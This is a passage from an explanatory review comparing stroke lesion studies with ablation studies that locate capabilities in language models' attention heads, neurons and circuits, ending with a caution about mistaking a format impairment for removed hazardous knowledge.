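Real stroke data can also fail to reveal negative contributions. Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, estimated Shapley values for movement of the left arm and leg in 272 patients. They identified three contributors, all nerve pathways in the right hemisphere: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract and a pathway that links the cortex to the cerebellum. They explain that damage to a negative contributor could improve a patient's score, but all three contributors they found were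 positive.

This is weak evidence that no region hinders movement. The procedure repeatedly merged the regions with the smallest contributions into a single "rest of the brain". If "smallest" means the lowest signed value, negative regions would have been merged first. Their effects could then have cancelled out those of slightly helpful regions, leaving the merged region with no significant contribution. The score also recorded only whether movement was normal or impaired, so it couldn't show a patient doing better than normal.

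One study can't establish how stroke researchers in general treat negative contributions, but some have debated whether these effects are real. Toba and colleagues replied in a 2020 exchange titled "Inhibition between human brain areas or methodological artefact?"

### The two fields compared

Neuroscientists call improvements after damage "paradoxical", which implies that they are exceptions that need explaining. The term also serves as a hypothesis about mechanism. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* (2026) applies it to patients who start producing art compulsively as their frontal and temporal lobes degenerate, possibly because visual areas at the back of the brain are no longer inhibited. Other neuroscientists rank harmful components along with all the others. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit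 and colleagues, 2024) compares a harmful component to an unskilled musician whose removal improves the orchestra. That comparison suits a component that adds only errors, but it doesn't fit node −4, which did no harm while the loop was working.

Research on language models varies just as much. McDougall and colleagues worked out what a negative attention head does on ordinary text, while methods score higher on circuit metrics such as CPR when they leave such heads out. The differences between individual studies therefore seem larger than any difference between the fields.

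Inhibition in the brain means that one neuron makes another less active, whereas a negative signed effect means that a component makes performance worse. In the Space Invaders network, the inhibitory loop has the most positive effect of any connection, while the excitatory input from node −4 has a negative effect. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads also help by suppressing attention to the wrong name.

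Most neurons in the brain are either excitatory or inhibitory, whereas a component in a transformer can add a vector in one direction on one input and in the opposite direction on another. But a neuron's type doesn't determine its effect on behaviour. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* (Hoffmann, 2013) describes a pathway in which the cortex excites inhibitory neurons deep in the brain. These suppress other inhibitory neurons that would otherwise restrain the thalamus, so the thalamus becomes more active and excites the cortex. Researchers who know a cell's type therefore still have to trace the pathway to find out whether the cell helps.

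Brains also change after damage. Toba and colleagues tested patients about six months after their strokes. The motor cortex was missing from their list of contributors, and they suggest that intact pathways may have compensated for damage to it. A language model's weights stay the same during an ablation, so researchers can rule out relearning and study the immediate response of the other components. Animal researchers come close to this by briefly cooling a brain region. Researchers can also choose to retrain artificial networks, as Tian did to separate what a trained network loses from what the task requires.

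The contrast between chance lesions and exhaustive ones applies mainly to stroke research. Toba and colleagues had 272 patients, but their 151 regions, counting the merged one, have about $3 \times 10^{45}$ possible combinations of damage, so they used a model trained on those patients to predict the effects of the others. In GPT-2 small, researchers can test all 144 heads and every pair of them, but not every combination. Even Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample, since 51 connections have more than two quadrillion combinations.

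Researchers in both fields agree that a component's activity doesn't reveal its contribution. In a network trained to continue a chaotic signal, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues found a node whose activity barely fluctuated but which contributed heavily to the output because later steps amplified its effect. Researchers in both fields also lack a settled definition of what they are trying to locate. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* concludes that, for many regions, there is still no clear way to define a function that accounts for the region's part in different behaviours.

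The double lesion is probably the most useful method for interpretability researchers to borrow. If a head lowers performance by suppressing what another component writes, it should do less harm after researchers remove that component, as head 10.7 does without the name movers. A head that adds a wrong signal should do about the same harm either way.

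## How far capabilities have been located in language models

The strongest evidence so far that some capabilities are located in specific components comes from two 2026 studies, one of attention heads and one of MLP neurons. Both report something close to a double dissociation, in which removing different sets of components damages different abilities.

### Five heads for mathematics

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes a way to find the attention heads a model needs for a task without testing them one at a time. The researchers zero a random 1–5% of the heads, measure the model's accuracy on a sample of the task, and repeat this 100 or 200 times with different heads missing. They then fit a linear model to the results:

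$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head in place, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was removed in that run and 0 otherwise. The unknown $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from removing head $j$. It has the opposite sign to the head's signed effect, so the most helpful heads have the most negative $x_j$.

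Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, far more than the number of runs, so many sets of values for the $x_j$ would fit the results equally well. The fit therefore includes a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. This method can find the right heads only if few heads matter for the task (sparsity) and if removing several heads together has roughly the sum of their separate effects (additivity).

The researchers then remove the five heads with the most negative values. The table shows the effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and the average effect on four general benchmarks, which test reading, common sense, science and exam knowledge.

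| Model | Heads in the model | Normal accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Points lost on GSM8K | Points lost on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 32.9 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 65.7 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 78.5 | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | 63.5 | 31.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 82.6 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 45.8 | 23.3 | 0.2 |

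The researchers found similar sets of heads for writing code, swearing and rhyming, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models. Removing five coding heads lowered accuracy on short programs from 36% to zero in Qwen-2.5-14B, but only from 58% to 47% in Llama-3.1-8B. The average over general benchmarks can also understate the damage on a particular benchmark. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the coding heads lowered the average by 3.7 points, but it lowered the score on HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, by 9 points.

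In Llama-3.1-8B, removing heads chosen using GSM8K also lowered accuracy on bare arithmetic from 85% to 25%, which is good evidence that these heads matter for more than one dataset. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing such heads lowered arithmetic accuracy only from 52% to 50%, while accuracy on word problems fell by more than two thirds. The heads in that model seem to do something that word problems require and arithmetic doesn't.

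Two of the heads account for most of the lost mathematical performance in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier work on arithmetic, which the paper cites, found that one tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. Removing them may therefore stop the model from reading the numbers it has to combine, even if it can still work out which calculation a word problem calls for. The heads are necessary for mathematics in this model, and removing them hurts general benchmarks less, but they seem to be involved more in retrieving the numbers than in doing the mathematics.

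They are not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, models that kept a task's heads but lost most of the others performed poorly.

The paper also concludes that larger models localise capabilities more strongly. The maths results don't support this well, because larger models often have more accuracy to lose. The loss on GSM8K as a share of normal accuracy falls with size in the Llama models, from 69% at 1B to 62% at 3B and 52% at 8B. The Qwen models show no clear trend.

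### Checking the two assumptions

The paper's comparisons test whether the effects of removing heads add up. A one-pass search removes each head of Llama-3.1-8B separately and selects the five whose removal does the most damage. A repeated search selects the head whose removal does the most damage, retests the others with that head removed, and continues until it has five. If the effects were additive, both searches would select the same heads.

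| Search | Evaluations of the model | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| One pass | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Sparse regression | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

The last four columns give the points lost after removing the five chosen heads. The repeated search finds a more damaging set of heads on every task, by a wide margin for swearing and rhyming, so the heads' effects don't simply add.

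The maths heads show the same problem. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top one, two, three, four and five heads lowered the score by 28.1, 30.7, 33.8, 39.6 and 48.4 points. The fifth head added more to the loss than the second, third or fourth. If the ranking were right and the effects added, each head would add no more than the one before, so either the ranking is wrong or the heads interact, and probably both.

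An additive model may still be good enough for finding heads to remove. The regression and ProxySPEX, a method that also estimates interactions, found sets of maths heads whose removal did almost the same damage. ProxySPEX used 500 evaluations to search three layers, while the regression used 300 to search the whole model.

The evidence for sparsity is also mixed. The large effects of a few heads support it, but the identity of the rest is uncertain. With the settings used for maths in Llama-3.1-8B, each run removes about 20 heads, and each head is missing from only about two runs out of 100. With 100 runs, the regression recovers on average fewer than two of the five heads that the one-pass search finds, and with 300 runs it recovers fewer than three. The researchers explain that only two heads matter much for this task, so the others are close to interchangeable. That is reasonable, but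 it means that a published list of five heads doesn't show that all five have been located.

The regression needs about 50 times fewer evaluations than the repeated search and about 10 times fewer than the one-pass search, but neither figure includes the evaluations used for tuning. The paper recommends trying three numbers of runs (100, 200 and 300) with three proportions of missing heads. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the one-pass search needs.

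### Heads left out of the result

The search sometimes returns heads that many tasks depend on. The researchers call these universal heads and remove them from the lists before measuring specificity. Removing one universal head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to about 1% and average accuracy on the general benchmarks by 38 points. When asked to write programs, the damaged model kept returning a function that tests for prime numbers.

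Filtering out universal heads, which other tasks also need, makes sense when the goal is to disable only mathematics. But part of the specificity then comes from the filtering, and the remaining heads leave out some of what mathematics needs. A universal head is as necessary for GSM8K as any maths head, so the list of necessary components should include it.

The researchers also keep only heads whose removal lowers performance, although the same regression estimates negative effects without extra work, and some of these are large. Removing one head from the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B raised the number of swear words the model produced by about 40%. A search for swearing heads would discard this head despite its strong influence on swearing. "Components that lower performance" covers a later study that deliberately searched for such heads.

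### Neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models divide up abilities the way the human brain does. They tested six models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different brain network. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested physical reasoning, and nine tested social reasoning.

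Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different right answers, such as two additions that differ in one number. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt. For each task, they took the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the total, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

The overlap between two tasks' lists, as a share of the neurons on either list, averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Since the lists are the same length, this means two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons if they are from the same domain and about 6% if they are from different domains.

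The ablation experiment is more convincing because it never tests neurons on the task used to select them. Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did another task. The replacement values came from the paired prompt, which had a different right answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

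| Domain of the neurons | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is strong evidence for specificity, especially for language, but it is weaker for social reasoning, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. The overall figure of 25.9 also depends on how many tasks each domain has. Formal reasoning has the most, so it supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, and many of those pairs are closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers and adding three. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to about 19 points.

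The evidence for necessity is much weaker. When Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation, the separation between domains remained, but the losses within each domain were far smaller.

| Domain | Values from the other prompt | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
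| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Most of the reported effect therefore seems to come from the misleading information in the other prompt's values. When the neurons merely stop carrying useful information, the model keeps nearly all its accuracy on physical and social reasoning. Other neurons must be able to support those tasks, at least when the choice is between two answers.

### Whether the groups come from the prompts

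Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in wording. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two worked examples, and several social tasks use a similar one. A model could use the same neurons for two tasks because the prompts look alike.

Han and colleagues ran two controls to test whether similar prompts could explain the neuron overlap between tasks. First, they grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and compared the groups with the four domains, using an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Second, they ran a regression, in which being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for prompt similarity. However, the coefficient was only 0.14 with the best measure of prompt similarity, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with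 the other three. Some of the apparent organisation by ability may therefore be due to similar wording.

The other control was GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This counts against the idea that the prompts alone produce the four groups. But GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair, so the scores had little difference in behaviour to explain, and the lack of separate reasoning groups is not very surprising.

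Han and colleagues chose neurons using only positive scores, so their results don't show whether the neurons that oppose right answers also divide into domains. A neuron that supports arithmetic and suppresses physical reasoning would count as an arithmetic neuron.

### Larger circuits look less separate

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for circuits sufficient to perform each task and got a less clear-cut result. It compared formal language tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, with functional ones, such as IOI and naming a country's capital. For each task in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, it used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

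These circuits contain on average about 0.7% to 3% of the models' connections, so the study supports localisation in the sense of sufficiency. These percentages are a little misleading because every circuit includes every MLP layer, and circuits made of whole components rather than individual connections contain about a quarter of the model.

The circuits for two formal (grammatical) tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. If formal language had its own region, the circuits for different formal tasks should overlap heavily. Removing the connections that all circuits share lowered the median overlap across all pairs of tasks only from 0.11 to 0.10.

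Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one formal task recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. Between formal and functional tasks, the median was 1% in one direction and 5% in the other. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. This suggests that formal tasks share something, even though their circuits consist mostly of different connections. But 11% is too little for one task's circuit to be sufficient for another, so the result doesn't locate a general ability to use grammar.

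The disagreement with Han and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. They repeated their overlap analysis with longer lists of neurons:

| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap within a domain (%) | Overlap across domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 |

The last row is close to the 0.15 and 0.11 from the circuit study. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the tasks, models and units differ. Still, both results fit the idea that the few most influential neurons are fairly specific, while the larger set that a model needs to do the whole task is mostly shared or varies from task to task. Hanna and colleagues ranked connections by magnitude, so they included harmful ones, which may also add to the overlap.

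### Stable components and specific neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether the same components recur across examples of a task, which it calls consistency, and whether they are specific to that task. The researchers extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. They did this for six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP).

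Specificity was measured as the accuracy a task lost when its own circuit was removed, minus the accuracy it lost when the circuits of the other five tasks were removed. The table gives this difference and the median share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units and scoring method | Share that recurs | Extra loss from the task's own circuit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
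| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

For most tasks, removing either kind of circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same type. IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy. The components are usually necessary and stable but not specific. With that exception, the neurons are necessary and specific, but only a small fraction of those that matter on one example recur across the task. A preliminary test in Gemma-2-2B found that sparse autoencoder features behave much like neurons.

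The MLP layers probably explain most of the difference between this result and the finding that removing five heads can eliminate mathematics and little else. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, and removing whole MLP layers is likely to damage every capability. Of the 17 components that all six circuits share in that model, 14 are MLP layers. The search for maths heads left the MLP layers intact and discarded universal heads.

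*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found addition to be an exception. Removing only the components exclusive to one circuit in a pair usually harmed that circuit's task no more than other tasks. Removing those exclusive to the addition circuit, however, cut accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks. Two quite different methods therefore both indicate that arithmetic depends on a few components that other tasks use much less. Arithmetic may be the best-located capability so far, but it is unusually narrow.

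Any single list of components is hard to trust because the choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of task. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for attention heads whose removal makes a language model's output resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

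The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who were retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a sandwich. It also learned to recognise garbled output that no person would produce. The search removes heads in order of how much removing each one alone raises the classifier's score for a chosen type of aphasia, and stops when the score passes 0.5. It then puts back every head it can without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and type. In one case, making Llama-2-13B-chat tell *Cinderella* in fragments required removing 101 heads.

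For a median of 83% of the heads in a lesion, restoring that head alone while the model reads the prompt undoes the lesion. This is weak evidence for a tightly connected circuit in which every part is necessary, because the search restores every head the lesion can do without, so the final set can contain only heads whose return lowers the score to 0.5 or below. Undoing the lesion also rarely means recovery, since the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as garbled and only 13% as normal speech.

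The lesions are not specific to a type of aphasia either. Broca and Wernicke lesions in the same model share a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, three times as many as chance would produce overall. Given new prompts, the damaged models made more language errors than before, but they showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The heads are therefore necessary for normal language in general, but these results do not locate the separate abilities that Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia impair.

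In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed all or part of one weight matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters each. They did not search for a particular outcome, but scored more than 112,000 answers for symptoms of aphasia. The damaged models' symptoms looked largely unlike those of patients. Repetition loops appeared in 43% of the models' answers and 11% of the speech samples from patients and controls. Unclear meaning appeared in 14% of the answers and 45% of the speech samples.

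Some coarse localisation emerged. Damage to the MLP matrices led more often to vague or off-topic answers, while damage to attention affected fluency and word form relatively more. Damage to the earliest layers caused most of the grammatical symptoms, and damage after about 70% of the model's depth had almost no effect. These differences recurred across three model families but were small. The attention and MLP symptom profiles differed by an average of 3.7 percentage points across all symptoms. This supports the view that broad parts of the network are weakly specialised, but not that a small set of components is responsible for grammar.

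In a smaller follow-up with a 7-billion-parameter model, damaging any single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and Roll and colleagues had to damage several layers at once to produce any. This looks like redundancy, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing a single head made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself, unless the models or the tested layers differ in some important way.

### Using a location to change a model

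A practical test of a location is whether it helps someone change the model. The locations found by causal tracing didn't help with editing single facts, as the first section explained. More recent experiments give only indirect evidence on this question, because they remove or imitate abilities rather than rewrite facts.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests why edits can have side effects. If many tasks depend on the same MLP layers, rewriting a matrix in one of them to change a single fact may alter other behaviours too. The layer can be necessary for the fact without being specific to it. The paper's results for neurons make more precise edits seem possible, but editing the neurons that matter for one prompt might miss those that matter when the prompt is rephrased.

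The aphasia study found that removing heads may be a good way to disrupt an ability without being the best way to control it. The researchers also computed the average difference between a model's activations on patients' transcripts and on healthy speakers' transcripts, and added it to the residual stream of an undamaged model. On new prompts, the classifier labelled 67 of 153 answers as the intended type of aphasia, compared with only 1 of 139 for the head lesions in the same models. The added difference reflects what distinguishes the two sets of activations, so this result supports the fourth meaning of localisation, that some part of the network holds the relevant information. The researchers had found the lesions by their effects, which didn't carry over to the new prompts.

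Attempts to repair the lesions by removing the corresponding direction from the damaged models did not give strong evidence for that direction. The removal changed the classifier's verdict for 53 of 54 lesions, but removing random directions changed it for 50 or 51, and nearly all the "repaired" answers were garbled.

Mislocating hazardous knowledge could do real harm. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* applies its search to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In Llama-3.1-8B, no search found heads whose removal caused a large drop in score. Removing the five heads that the regression selected for biology lowered the score by only half a point.

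In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head in the first layer lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous biology from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell to about chance on MMLU, which covers ordinary exam subjects in the same format, but didn't fall at all on a different set of science questions. The researchers suggest that the head handles a particular format of multiple-choice question. If they are right, removing the head left the model's knowledge of biology intact and only impaired its ability to answer questions in that format. Someone who tested only the biology questions could have mistaken this for a loss of knowledge.
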